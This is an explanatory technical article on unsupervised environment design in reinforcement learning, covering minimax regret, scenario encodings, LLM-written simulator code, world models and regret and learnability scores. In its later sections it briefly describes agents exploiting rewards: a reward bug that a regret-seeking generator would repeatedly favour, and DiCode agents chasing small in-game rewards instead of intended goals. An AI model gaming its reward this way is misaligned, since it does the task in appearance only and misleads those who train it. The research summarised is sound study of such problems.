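# Unsupervised environment design for generating rare and out-of-distribution training and test scenarios

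## What unsupervised environment design is

Unsupervised environment design (UED) is a family of methods in which an algorithm, rather than a person, chooses the situations in which an AI agent trains. The agent usually learns by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error guided by a numerical reward, and the situations usually come from a simulator with adjustable settings. The UED algorithm changes those settings during training, most often to find situations where the agent does worse than it could. Engineers can also use this approach to choose situations for testing a system. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named the problem and defined it mathematically in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*.

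Unsupervised environment design (UED) addresses a common problem in training robots in simulation. Agents often do badly when a situation differs even slightly from the ones in training, and a developer who tries to list every situation that matters will miss some. For example, a robot that picks objects out of warehouse bins may find them in a great many arrangements, some stacked on others, and the developer may not know beforehand which arrangements are typical. With UED, the developer specifies what can vary, and the algorithm decides which variations the agent practises on. "Unsupervised" refers only to this choice of variations, since a person still writes the simulator and the reward.

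### An agent in a maze

Many of the experiments in this field use mazes, which can illustrate the basic terms. An agent starts on one square of a grid and has to reach a goal square. At each step it observes the few squares near it, takes an action such as turning or moving forward, and receives a reward, typically zero until it reaches the goal. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what it has observed into actions. Samvelyan (2024) defines these terms clearly in a doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, and points out that an agent with only a partial view has to base its actions on the history of what it has seen and done, because its current view may not reveal where it is.

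The return is the total reward from one episode, usually with later rewards discounted: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. An agent that reaches the goal quickly therefore gets a higher return than one that takes longer.

The walls, the start and the goal can all vary, and each way of fixing them gives a scenario, which is one fully specified situation the agent can be placed in. The technical literature calls this a "level", a word from video games. The scenario space is the set of all scenarios that the simulator can express. A 15-by-15 grid with a wall around the edge has 169 free squares, and there are more than 10⁴⁰ ways to put 50 walls on them, so no agent can train on every scenario. *PACE* (2026) gives this as the motivation for UED, because an agent will only ever encounter a small subset of the scenarios and a lot depends on which subset.

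### The underspecified environment

Reinforcement learning researchers normally describe a task of this kind as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP consists of the possible states, actions and observations, rules for how actions change the state and what the agent observes in each state, a reward function and a discount factor. Dennis and colleagues add a set Θ of free parameters, which the developer leaves unspecified, and call this an underspecified POMDP, or UPOMDP. Choosing a setting θ from Θ yields an ordinary POMDP, and *COvolve* (2026) describes a UPOMDP as a set of POMDPs. In the maze, θ gives the positions of the walls, the start and the goal. The original definition also lets the parameters change at every time step, which covers cases like a simulated robot that receives a different push at each step.

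If the agent can observe θ, the formalism becomes what Samvelyan and others call a contextual decision process. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this and several related formalisms, including processes in which a hidden parameter controls how the world responds to actions. An agent that cannot observe θ may face two scenarios that look identical but require opposite actions.

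UED is a rule, written Λ, that takes the agent's current policy and returns a probability distribution over the free parameters. Training starts with a random policy, and the agent trains on scenarios drawn from the distribution that Λ returns for it. Λ then takes the improved policy and returns a new distribution, and the loop repeats until the policy settles or the computing budget runs out. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) writes the distribution at training iteration k as pₖ. The main division among methods is whether pₖ changes during training. Domain randomisation keeps it fixed, while adaptive methods change it according to the agent's learning history.

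This definition does not require training. *Towards Agent-based Test Support Systems* (2025) uses the same formalism, with θ as the design of a test, so choosing scenarios means choosing experimental conditions.

### Rare, out-of-distribution and high-stakes

People discussing "edge cases" tend to conflate three properties that can occur independently. A scenario is rare if a given distribution seldom produces it, out-of-distribution if it is unlike what the training distribution produces, and high-stakes if failure in it has serious consequences.

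In the maze tests that Dennis and colleagues ran, the first two properties did not always occur together. Two of the test mazes, one empty and one with 50 blocks, had block counts outside the training distribution's range, but the simulator could build both, so they lay inside the scenario space. The researchers expected these mazes to be easy, and agents from every training method did well on them, though one method was noticeably weaker on the 50-block maze. Another test, Four Rooms, had an ordinary number of blocks in an unlikely arrangement, with walls dividing the grid into four chambers. It was in-distribution and simple, since a nearly straight path usually reaches the goal. Yet Jaques and Dennis (2021), in *PAIRED*, a blog post about the same work, show an agent trained on random mazes that cannot find the goal there. It had never learned to walk around walls, because random placement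 hardly ever makes any. At least in this setting, whether a maze is out-of-distribution is a poor guide to how hard an agent will find it.

Difficult environments can also be rare in a more systematic way. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) describes mazes with a locked door and a key. In most random layouts, the door does not block the way to the goal, so the agent can treat it as a wall and ignore the key. The door blocks the way in only a very small share of layouts, and those are potentially the hardest mazes to learn because the agent has to fetch the key first.

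The stakes of a scenario are also distinct from its rarity, and research on driving measures the two separately. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses a continuous safety measure f, such as the shortest time to collision during a simulated drive, to capture how dangerous a drive was, and a distribution P₀ of ordinary traffic to capture how often such a drive happens. It then estimates P₀(f(X) ≤ γ), the probability that safety is at or below a threshold γ (a safety limit, not the discount factor). Danger and rarity coincide often enough in road traffic that *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) treats the rarity of safety-critical events, combined with the large number of variables in a traffic scene, as the root of the safety problem. However, merging at rush hour is common even though mistakes there can be serious, while an odd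 wall pattern in a maze is rare and failing on it loses only one episode.

In UED, only the reward function represents how serious an outcome is. If it subtracts the same amount for a scratched bumper as for an injured pedestrian, no choice of scenarios will teach the agent that the injury is worse.

### Three rules for choosing a policy

When nobody knows how often each scenario will come up once the agent is in use, choosing the agent's policy is what decision theorists call a decision under ignorance. Dennis and colleagues noticed that three of the classical rules for such decisions correspond to three ways of generating scenarios.

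- **Average over random scenarios.** Laplace's principle of insufficient reason treats every setting as equally likely and chooses the policy with the highest average return. Domain randomisation is the matching generator: it draws the parameters uniformly, whatever the policy.
- **Maximise the worst return.** Wald's maximin rule chooses the policy whose lowest return is highest. The matching generator is an adversary that always proposes the scenario in which the current policy earns least.
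- **Minimise the worst regret.** Regret is the best return achievable in a scenario minus the return the agent gets there: Regret(π, θ) = maxπ′ U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ), where U is the expected return and π′ ranges over all policies. Savage's minimax regret rule chooses the policy whose largest regret over all scenarios is as small as possible.

A small example shows how much the rules can disagree. In it, random sampling produces ordinary scenarios, rare ones that a suitable policy could solve, and impossible ones, such as a maze whose goal is walled in. Policy A is perfect on the ordinary scenarios but fails on the rare ones. Policy B is slightly slower but solves both kinds.

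| | Ordinary | Rare | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of random draws | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Best achievable return | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Return of policy A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Return of policy B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Regret of policy A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Regret of policy B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

A has the higher average, 0.98 against 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.891 for B. Domain randomisation therefore pushes an agent towards A unless the rare scenario makes up at least about a tenth of all draws.

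The worst return is 0 for both policies, so maximin cannot separate them. Without the impossible scenario, maximin would choose B, 0.9 to 0. The problem is worse during training, because an adversary rewarded for lowering the agent's return does best by making the task unsolvable, which leaves the agent nothing to learn from. Dennis and colleagues saw this with a simulated hopping robot whose adversary applied forces to its joints. Once they lifted the limits on those forces, the robot's reward fell to zero for the rest of training. Maximin can also make a bad choice between policies. If one policy scores 0 in both of two scenarios and another scores 100 in one and −1 in the other, maximin picks the one that always scores 0.

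The largest regret is 1 for A and 0.1 for B, so minimax regret selects B. The impossible scenario does not affect the comparison, because no policy could have done better there and every policy's regret is therefore zero.

B gives up a tenth of the return in 98 cases out of 100, so A would be the better choice if the random sampler matched the conditions of use and the reward recorded everything that matters. Dennis and colleagues accept that UED may be unnecessary where a designer has an accurate model of the test conditions or can list the important cases.

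Drawing a rare scenario more often, without an adaptive rule, requires knowing in advance which scenario to favour, and in some cases no fixed weighting works. Suppose there are five scenarios and a steady policy earns 75 in each. Each of five rival policies earns 100 in four scenarios and 0 in the other, and each fails in a different scenario. The rivals' average return is 80 in every scenario, so under any fixed weighting at least one rival averages 80 or more and beats the steady policy, even though the steady policy is the only one that never fails. Λ takes the policy as its input so that the weights can depend on the policy and each rival can be tested where it is weak.

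For minimax regret, Λ puts some probability on the scenario with the highest regret and the rest on a baseline distribution. The proportions depend on the policy and are chosen so that the policy with the highest expected return also has the smallest worst-case regret. More generally, Dennis and colleagues show that, under reasonable assumptions, UED and decisions under ignorance are the same problem. The main assumption, which is weak, is that a ranking must not place one policy above another if the first policy's best outcome is worse than the second's worst.

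### When minimax regret guarantees success

The strongest argument for regret is a theorem in the same paper. Suppose every achievable return is either a success, between S_min and S_max, or a failure, between F_min and F_max. Suppose also that the gap between the two classes, S_min − F_max, is larger than the spread of returns within either class. Finally, suppose a single policy can succeed in every scenario where success is possible. Then minimax regret chooses such a policy.

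Let C be the gap. A policy that succeeds wherever possible has a regret of at most S_max − S_min in a solvable scenario and at most F_max − F_min in an unsolvable one. Both are less than C, so its worst-case regret is too. Any policy that fails in a solvable scenario has a regret of at least C there, so a policy with the smallest worst-case regret must succeed in every solvable scenario. In the table above, the successes lie between 0.9 and 1 and the failures are all 0, so the conditions hold, and B is the policy described in the theorem.

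The theorem's guarantee can fail without the condition on the gap. Suppose success gives a return between 0.1 and 1 depending on speed, and failure gives 0. The best possible return is 1 in an easy scenario and 0.1 in a hard one. A policy that scores 1 and 0 has a worst regret of 0.1, while a policy that solves both slowly, scoring 0.5 and 0.1, has a worst regret of 0.5. Minimax regret therefore prefers the policy that fails the hard scenario. The usual reward in these grid mazes gives successes exactly this range, because it is 1 minus 0.9 times the fraction of the time limit used. Strictly speaking, then, the theorem does not cover the benchmark that provides much of the field's evidence. Good results there are evidence that regret is useful in practice, but the proof does not support them.

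The existence condition can fail too. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) give the example of two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is at the left end in one and at the right end in the other, and the agent earns 1 for the correct end and −1 for the wrong one. A policy that always turns left has a regret of 0 in the first maze and 2 in the second. Tossing a coin gives an average return of 0 and a regret of 1 in both, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret. This regret is irreducible because the agent cannot observe which maze it is in. In such cases, a minimax regret policy is still guaranteed never to have more regret than this unavoidable worst case. Many policies satisfy that bound, and Beukman and colleagues stress that they may differ a good deal in the scenarios an agent commonly meets.

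Even when every condition holds, the theorem describes only the policy that the rule selects, and training still has to find that policy. The usual argument treats training as a game in which a teacher proposes scenarios to raise the student's regret and the student tries to lower it. If the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the student's policy is a minimax regret policy. Dennis and colleagues note that multi-agent learning may not converge to an equilibrium. Regret also depends on the best achievable return, which is usually unknown, so practical methods estimate regret. PAIRED, the algorithm Dennis and colleagues introduce, uses a second agent's return in place of the best achievable return.

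The guarantee also covers only scenarios in the specified space, Θ. Worst regret is the maximum over Θ, so a scenario that the simulator cannot express is never counted, however often the agent meets it in use. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), which applies the rule to agents that competently pursue an unintended goal, limits its own robustness result to shifts within the specified space.

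## Defining the scenarios a generator can produce

Before an algorithm can choose scenarios, a developer has to define the scenario space by deciding what may vary and how to write a scenario down so that the simulator can build it. The written form, called the scenario's encoding, can be anything from a short list of numbers to a computer program.

Each encoding also needs a way to detect scenarios that are invalid or unsolvable. A scenario is valid if the simulator can run it and the situation it describes makes sense, and it is solvable if some policy can succeed in it. A sampler that produces many unsolvable scenarios wastes most of the training run.

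### Physical parameters

The simplest encoding is a fixed-length list of numbers, such as the friction of a floor, the mass of a load and the strength of the wind. The developer gives each number a range. This encoding can express rare extremes and rare combinations, like a heavy load on a slippery floor in strong wind, but it can't express anything the list has no entry for, such as an animal in the road.

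Drawing a scenario takes almost no computation, and the ranges prevent most validity problems. They can still allow unsolvable scenarios, as happened when Dennis and colleagues lifted the limits on the forces an adversary could apply to a hopping robot. The developer has to set the ranges by judgement or test their extremes with a policy known to be strong.

### Placing objects one at a time

A maze is easier to describe as a series of placements. PAIRED's generator places the agent, the goal and then the walls, one square at a time, which turns a single choice among more than 10⁴⁰ layouts into about fifty choices among at most 169 squares. The generator can produce any arrangement of these objects, including Four Rooms. A generator that also placed keys and doors could put a locked door across the only route to the goal. A generator can build web pages the same way, from elements such as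 buttons and text fields.

Placing objects one at a time makes the generator harder to train, because it gets feedback on whether a layout was useful only after it has placed the last object and the agent has tried the layout. Checking solvability is easy in a plain maze. A program marks the free squares connected to the agent's starting square and checks whether the goal is among them. Keys and doors complicate this because the squares an agent can reach then depend on what it is carrying.

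An agent can still learn the wrong behavior from a layout that passes all these checks. *Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post from a university research group, gives the example of an agent looking for the exit of a cave. In the caves that matter, plants tend to grow near the exit and lava lies deep inside. A generator that can put any tile anywhere could start placing lava beside the exit because the agent finds those caves harder, and the agent would then learn to search in the wrong direction.

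### Varying the task as well as the layout

In the mazes described so far, the task is always to reach the goal. Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) also vary the task in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*. Their layouts have up to six rooms joined by doors and contain coloured keys, balls and squares. A task is a chain of one to five steps, such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square", and the agent earns a reward of 1 for finishing the chain. They encode each task as a reward machine, a small diagram whose states record how much of the task the agent has completed.

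Pairing tasks with layouts can create traps that a layout alone does not contain. In one hand-designed test, the agent has to stand in front of a square, but it can no longer finish the task if it unlocks a blue door to reach one of the squares. Unlocking the same door could be harmless under a different instruction.

However, most random pairs of tasks and layouts are unsolvable. When Furelos-Blanco and colleagues drew the two independently, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable, largely because the task involved an object missing from the layout. When they restricted each task to objects in its layout, the figure rose to 83.4%. A pair can still be unsolvable under this restriction, for example because a key is out of reach.

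They measured these shares with a purpose-built check. It follows each path through the reward machine and tests at every step whether the agent can reach the objects involved. If the agent cannot, the check opens a locked door whose key is within reach and repeats the test. It must track different orders of opening doors, because an agent that unlocks the only locked green door can no longer complete a later step that requires standing in front of a locked green door.

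The choice of sampler had a large effect on training. With independent pairs, domain randomisation produced agents that solved almost nothing. Two adaptive methods, which store scenarios with high estimated regret and replay them, did far better because their stores gradually filled with solvable pairs. With the restricted tasks, domain randomisation caught up, solving about 92% of the hand-designed tests, while the adaptive methods improved by only 1–3%. A simple rule about which tasks to draw therefore removed nearly all of the adaptive methods' advantage in this domain, although a developer can write such a rule only after working out why most scenarios fail.

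### Simulator code written by a language model

A scenario can also be a program. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, had a language model write scenarios for Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters on a series of underground floors. Their system, DiCode, repeats four steps:

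1. It picks a stored scenario that the agent solves at least half the time, provided that the agent rarely solves any variants already made from it. It favours scenarios with high learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate.
2. The language model receives a description of that scenario and the agent's success rates, and produces a description of a new scenario, for example the same crafting job with fewer materials nearby.
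3. The language model turns the description into Python code.
4. The agent plays the result briefly, and the system discards any program that fails to compile or crashes.

The code can lay out the terrain, place creatures and supplies, choose the agent's starting equipment and set a goal from the game's list of achievements. This lets it create rare situations directly. For example, an agent that keeps dying near the surface will rarely see the deeper floors, but the code can start it there with the tools it needs.

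After 2 billion simulation steps, DiCode's agents had an average return of 48.55 on 1,024 unseen Craftax worlds, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative. The difference was largest late in the game. DiCode's agents entered the second underground floor in 32% of episodes, compared with 9% for the best alternative. In 15% of episodes, they defeated a type of monster there that agents trained with the other methods never defeated.

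The strongest alternative was ordinary training on the game, with no curriculum. The other UED methods in the comparison could choose only among random seeds, the numbers from which the game builds its terrain. A seed does not control the combat rules or the order in which skills unlock, so selecting seeds could not make the later skills easier to practise.

In further tests of DiCode, code helped only when the system used it to change the world in response to what the agent could do. The return fell to 42.82 when the language model could choose a goal but not change the world. It was 41.12, about the same as ordinary training, when the model could change the world but received no information about the agent's progress.

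A DiCode run took about 32 hours, compared with 9 for ordinary training on the same hardware. Compiling new code took 14 of the 32 hours, and the language model also needed four GPUs. Every method had the same number of simulation steps but not the same computing time, so some of DiCode's advantage may come from the extra computing.

The validity check is also weak, because it tests only whether the code runs and not whether the agent can reach the goal. About 60% of the programs passed. An impossible goal has a success rate of zero and therefore a learnability of zero, so DiCode stops favouring it, but only after the agent has wasted some training on it.

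### Learned world models

A learned world model replaces the hand-written simulator with a neural network trained mostly on video to predict what the agent's cameras will show after each action. Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds* describes Genie 3, which turns a text description into a photorealistic world that a user can move through in real time. A further prompt can change the weather or add a character partway through. Interaction lasts a few minutes rather than hours, and agents have a limited range of actions. The company also calls accurate interaction between several independent agents an open research problem, which matters a good deal for traffic scenarios.

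Waymo (2026) adapted Genie 3 to driving. The resulting World Model generates both camera images and lidar, the laser distance measurements its cars also use. Engineers can control a scene by changing the car's own driving, rearranging the road and other road users, or describing what they want in words. The company published simulations of scenes its fleet could hardly collect in useful numbers, such as a tornado, an elephant, a flooded street with floating furniture and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way.

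These demonstrations show that the model can render the scenes. Waymo did not publish measurements of how accurately the simulated objects behave or whether practising on such scenes improved its cars' driving. The announcement describes engineers choosing the scenes, so the World Model provides a space of scenarios but not an algorithm for searching it.

For *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a Google DeepMind team adapted the video model Veo 2 to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would see. They edited a photograph of a real tabletop, for instance by adding an unfamiliar toy, and let the robot's policy act in the resulting video for several seconds. They then built the edited scenes on real tables and compared the policy's results in video and reality, using more than 1,600 real trials across the whole study. The scenes were out-of-distribution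 for the policy but within the range that the video model could render.

For the strongest policy, the model correctly predicted that a new object to handle would reduce performance the most, followed by a new background and then extra clutter. Predicted and actual success rates had a correlation of 0.86, though this was calculated from only a handful of averages. The predicted success rates were consistently too low. On this evidence, a world model can help identify which kinds of change are dangerous, but its predicted failure rates can't be used as estimates of real ones.

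Other results are less favourable. *PolaRiS* (2025), which promotes a rival method that reconstructs real scenes, concludes that video models need further advances before they can evaluate robots across varied tasks. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that their world model underestimated how well familiar actions would work and overestimated how well unfamiliar ones would. For finding rare failures, this overestimation is a more serious problem than Veo's low predictions, because the model can predict success when an unusual action would fail.

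Driving models can have a similar bias. According to *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a model trained mainly on routine driving tends to generate plausible-looking video in which an impending collision ends harmlessly, because its training footage contains very few crashes. Adding footage of real accidents helped. The researchers also warn that a model that predicts too many collisions would encourage needless braking.

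Visual quality is a poor guide to whether a world model has these faults. In *WorldLens*, Liang, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested driving world models on several kinds of realism and found that those with convincing textures often violated physics. *Toward Physically Consistent Driving Video World Models under Challenging Trajectories* (2026) reports progress from explicitly checking whether a requested path is physically feasible. But the review *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) finds that the field still has no standard way to measure realism, coverage of rare events or the effect on driving safety.

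World models are also slow to run, and *RoboWorld* (2026) points out that their errors can build up over a long simulation and bias the scores. Solvability is harder to check in a world model than in a maze because there is no map to search. An engineer could replay a simulated crash with different steering to see whether the car could have avoided it, but the answer would be only as reliable as the model's physics.

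### Why useful scenarios become scarce

A richer encoding can express more rare cases, but the number of useless cases usually grows even faster. Suppose a scenario is useful only if each of d independent parameters falls in one particular half of its range. Then the useful share of the space is (1/2)ᵈ, which is about 1 in 1,000 with 10 parameters. With 50 parameters it is about 1 in 10¹⁵, so random sampling will practically never find a useful scenario.

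Real parameters are rarely independent, and some do not affect usefulness at all, but the task-layout pairs show the same pattern. These are the solvable shares that Furelos-Blanco and colleagues measured for six-room layouts with 17–20 objects:

| Steps in the task | Task drawn independently | Task restricted to objects in the layout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 85.8% |
| 2 | 10.6% | 80.9% |
| 3 | 4.2% | 78.5% |
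| 4 | 1.5% | 76.8% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 75.1% |

With independent sampling, each extra step divides the solvable share by 2.5 to 3. The restriction nearly stops this decline. Adding rooms and objects raises the solvable share, because a fuller layout is more likely to contain whatever the task mentions. In a single room with one or two objects, only 0.9% of one-step tasks are solvable. Useful scenarios therefore become scarcer as more conditions have to hold together, and a larger space does not always add conditions.

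The cave blog post describes an extreme case, a robot simulator that accepts any file in YAML, a common text format for settings. Nearly all such files are meaningless, and the post argues that no generator could search them efficiently without prior knowledge. DRED, a method from the same researchers, learns that knowledge from examples. It trains a generative model on a starting set of realistic scenarios and blends pairs of them to make new ones. In their experiments, DRED's agents did two to three times better than the next best method on harder scenarios that kept the same underlying rules.

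Narrowing the space this way can exclude useful scenarios, depending on how the developer does it. Excluding tasks that name a missing object loses nothing, because those tasks are impossible. But a model fitted to examples may exclude any kind of event that the examples lack, and developers usually have few examples of rare events.

Even when every scenario is usable, more variety does not always improve training. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained agents that take both images and text as input on up to 200 types of environment, while keeping the computing budget fixed. Performance rose and fell as they added types, partly because different environments pushed the agent's network in conflicting directions. A selected set of 30 types worked better than the full pool.

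### Limits on coverage and reward

A search can find only scenarios that the space contains. In Craftax, DiCode's programs run on a fixed game engine, and the language model can adjust the engine's rules only through about a dozen settings, such as how much damage monsters do. The model's instructions give flying zombies as an example of something it cannot create. Mitsides and colleagues accept this limit because the fixed engine keeps every scenario consistent with the game's physics.

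A developer can read the code of a hand-written simulator and list the scenarios it cannot produce. It is much harder to tell what a world model cannot produce. If an engineer requests a crash and the model renders a near miss, that crash is effectively outside the scenario space, even though the engineer could describe it in the prompt and cannot see the problem from the video alone.

The reward also has to be correct in whatever unusual cases the generator reaches. In DiCode, for example, agents pursued Craftax's frequent small rewards for things like eating and collecting wood instead of the goal that each generated scenario was built to teach. The generator also could not distinguish a goal that the agent ignored from one that was too hard. Mitsides and colleagues added a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's average return in the ordinary game, and withheld rewards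 for any achievement that the starting state already satisfied.

World models make this harder because a video has no internal record of events that can be used to calculate a reward. Quevedo and colleagues used a model that interprets images and text to judge whether the robot had succeeded, so their results depend on that model as well as on the simulated physics.

Searching for high regret can make a reward error much worse. Suppose doing a task properly earns 1 in every scenario, but in one strange layout a bug lets the agent collect the reward ten times. An agent that does the task properly there has a regret of 9, while its regret elsewhere is at most 1 if returns never fall below zero. A generator that maximises regret will therefore produce the strange layout repeatedly, whereas random sampling might never produce it. Minimax regret will also favour a policy that exploits the bug.

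## Scoring which scenarios are worth generating

A UED algorithm ranks scenarios by giving each one a score. Ideally the score would measure how much training on a scenario will improve the agent, but nobody knows that in advance. Researchers have proposed several substitutes, which differ mainly in the information needed to calculate them.

### Failure rate, true regret and learnability

The scores are easiest to compare on pass-or-fail tasks. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns 0, and p is the agent's success rate in a scenario.

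The **failure rate** is 1 − p, where p is the agent's success rate. The algorithm needs only enough episodes to estimate p. A generator that maximises the failure rate is equivalent to the maximin adversary, so it favours impossible scenarios.

**True regret** is the best achievable success rate minus p. It equals 1 − p if some policy can always succeed and 0 if the scenario is impossible. A search program can compute the best achievable rate for a plain maze, but few simulators allow this, so PAIRED relies on a second agent.

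**Learnability**, the score that DiCode uses, is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a scenario. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) interpret p as the chance that an episode gives the agent a success to learn from, and 1 − p as the room left for improvement, so their product roughly measures expected improvement. It peaks at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. It is also the variance of a pass-or-fail result, so it measures how inconsistent the agent is. The formula comes from earlier work by Tzannetos and colleagues, who showed that in two simple learning settings, choosing the task with the highest learnability gives the greatest expected improvement at each step.

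### Estimating regret from the agent's predictions

Many reinforcement learning agents have a value function, a network V that predicts the return the agent will get from its current position. Training already produces these predictions, so comparing them with the actual returns takes almost no extra compute. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) proposed two regret estimates based on this comparison.

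**Positive value loss (PVL)** measures how far the agent exceeded its own predictions. The prediction error at step t is δₜ = rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ), where rₜ is the reward and oₜ is the observation. PVL adds up the errors from each step onwards, replaces negative totals with zero, and averages over the T steps of the episode:

PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max(Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ, 0)

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily later errors count. The idea is that an unexpectedly good episode shows a return the agent could achieve more often. Jiang and colleagues warn that the estimate is highly biased because it depends on the agent's current policy, which may be poor.

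**Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC)** replaces part of this calculation with the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the scenario, R_max:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V(oₜ))

The algorithm has to store R_max for each scenario. This value does not fall if the policy gets worse, but it can be well below the best achievable return.

Both formulas replaced an older score that used the absolute size of the prediction errors, so it counted outcomes that were worse than predicted as well as those that were better. Jiang and colleagues point out that this older score generally does not correspond to regret and can favour policies whose returns vary a lot.

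### Five scenarios compared

The table below gives these scores for five pass-or-fail scenarios, assuming that each episode has one decision and that the value function predicts p exactly. PVL is then 1 − p after a success and 0 after a failure, so its average is p(1 − p), the same as learnability.

| Scenario | p | Failure rate | True regret | Average PVL | MaxMC | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
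| Impossible | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable but never solved | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Solved 98% of the time | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0196 | 0.02 | 0.0196 |
| Mastered | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only true regret distinguishes the impossible scenario from the solvable one the agent has never solved. For both, the failure rate is 1 and learnability is 0. MaxMC is also 0 for both, because R_max is 0 when the agent has no recorded success. With any of the last three scores, the agent gets no deliberate practice on a hard but solvable scenario until it happens to succeed there, perhaps with skills it learned in other scenarios.

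*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns agents that must avoid unsafe states, raises this objection to learnability. Its method trains a classifier to predict which settings are feasible. In other domains, a solvability check like the one Furelos-Blanco and colleagues built for their pairs of tasks and layouts can serve the same purpose.

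Without such a check, ignoring scenarios the agent has never solved can be sensible, especially where most random scenarios are impossible. Mead and colleagues' new regret estimate can overrate unsolvable scenarios, so they set it to zero wherever the success rate is 0%. The estimate needs far fewer episodes than measuring success rates.

### Rare failures with a high cost

The scenario that the agent solves 98% of the time matters most for safety. Suppose a failure there returns −c instead of 0. The best policy still earns 1 and the agent earns 0.98 − 0.02c on average, so its regret is 0.02(1 + c). This regret is 2 when c = 99 and 0.5 when c = 24, which equals the regret in the half-solved scenario, where failure returns 0.

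Learnability remains 0.0196 whatever the value of c, because it depends only on how often the agent fails, not on how severe the failures are. The half-solved scenario therefore scores about 13 times as high, even if its failures are trivial. If a robot injures someone once in 50 attempts at a manoeuvre, a generator guided by learnability will neglect that manoeuvre as long as it can find enough scenarios that the robot solves about half the time. A generator guided by true regret would keep generating scenarios with that manoeuvre, provided that the reward reflects the injury's severity.

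Rutherford and colleagues restrict their method to deterministic tasks with pass-or-fail outcomes, and suggest the variance of the return as a possible replacement for other tasks. In this example the variance is 0.0196(1 + c)², which exceeds the half-solved scenario's 0.25 once c is above about 2.6. Variance would therefore restore some sensitivity to c. But it would also be high where the return depends on luck, and it is still zero where the agent always fails in the same way.

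The algorithm also has to observe the failure. If it runs ten episodes in the 98% scenario, there is an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) that all ten succeed, in which case its estimates of both failure rate and learnability will be zero. A failure that happens once in 10,000 episodes would take thousands of episodes per scenario to detect. A continuous safety measure, such as the shortest time to collision, can help because it also captures near misses in successful episodes.

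### What the common regret estimates select

Rutherford and colleagues tested whether PVL and MaxMC find useful scenarios. They used JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot uses laser distance readings to reach a goal without hitting anything. Their agent had trained with prioritised level replay (PLR), which stores high-scoring random scenarios and trains on them repeatedly. They gathered 2,500 random scenarios, spread evenly across ten bands of success rate, and ran the agent in each one again to compare the scores.

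MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that many mastered scenarios scored as high as useful ones.

Those correlations alone don't fully support the paper's main claim, that these estimates track success rate instead of regret. The scenarios the algorithms stored are better evidence. With MaxMC as the score, the agent already solved an average of 84% of attempts in PLR's stored scenarios, and the median was 98%. For ACCEL, which also makes small edits to stored scenarios, the average was 97%. Average learnability was 0.02 or less for both, so these agents spent much of their training on scenarios they could already solve.

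Rutherford and colleagues suspect that poor value predictions are the cause. The robot sees only its surroundings, so it often cannot tell an easy scenario from a hard one. In an extreme case, the value function might predict 0.8 everywhere. MaxMC would then be 0.2 for every scenario the agent had solved, no matter how often it succeeded. Average PVL would be 0.2p, where p is the success rate, giving 0.1 for a scenario solved half the time and 0.2 for one solved every time. Uninformative predictions like these make PVL rise with the success rate instead of equalling learnability, as it does when predictions are exact.

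The bias also helps avoid unsolvable scenarios. Mead and colleagues note that PVL and MaxMC are low for these scenarios, and that the same tendency makes both estimates higher for scenarios with high success rates. In the experiments with paired tasks and layouts, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues got significantly better agents with MaxMC than with PVL, though they add that PVL may have needed more tuning.

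### Sampling for Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues responded with an algorithm called Sampling for Learnability (SFL), which measures success rates directly:

1. It draws several thousand random scenarios, 5,000 by default, and runs the current policy in each without training on the results.
2. It calculates p(1 − p) for each scenario and keeps the highest-scoring ones, typically between 100 and 1,000.
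3. It trains the agent on scenarios from this set, in some domains mixed with new random ones.
4. After a fixed number of policy updates, often 50, it builds a new set with the improved policy.

The scenarios that SFL selected had an average success rate of 59% and an average learnability of 0.22, close to the maximum.

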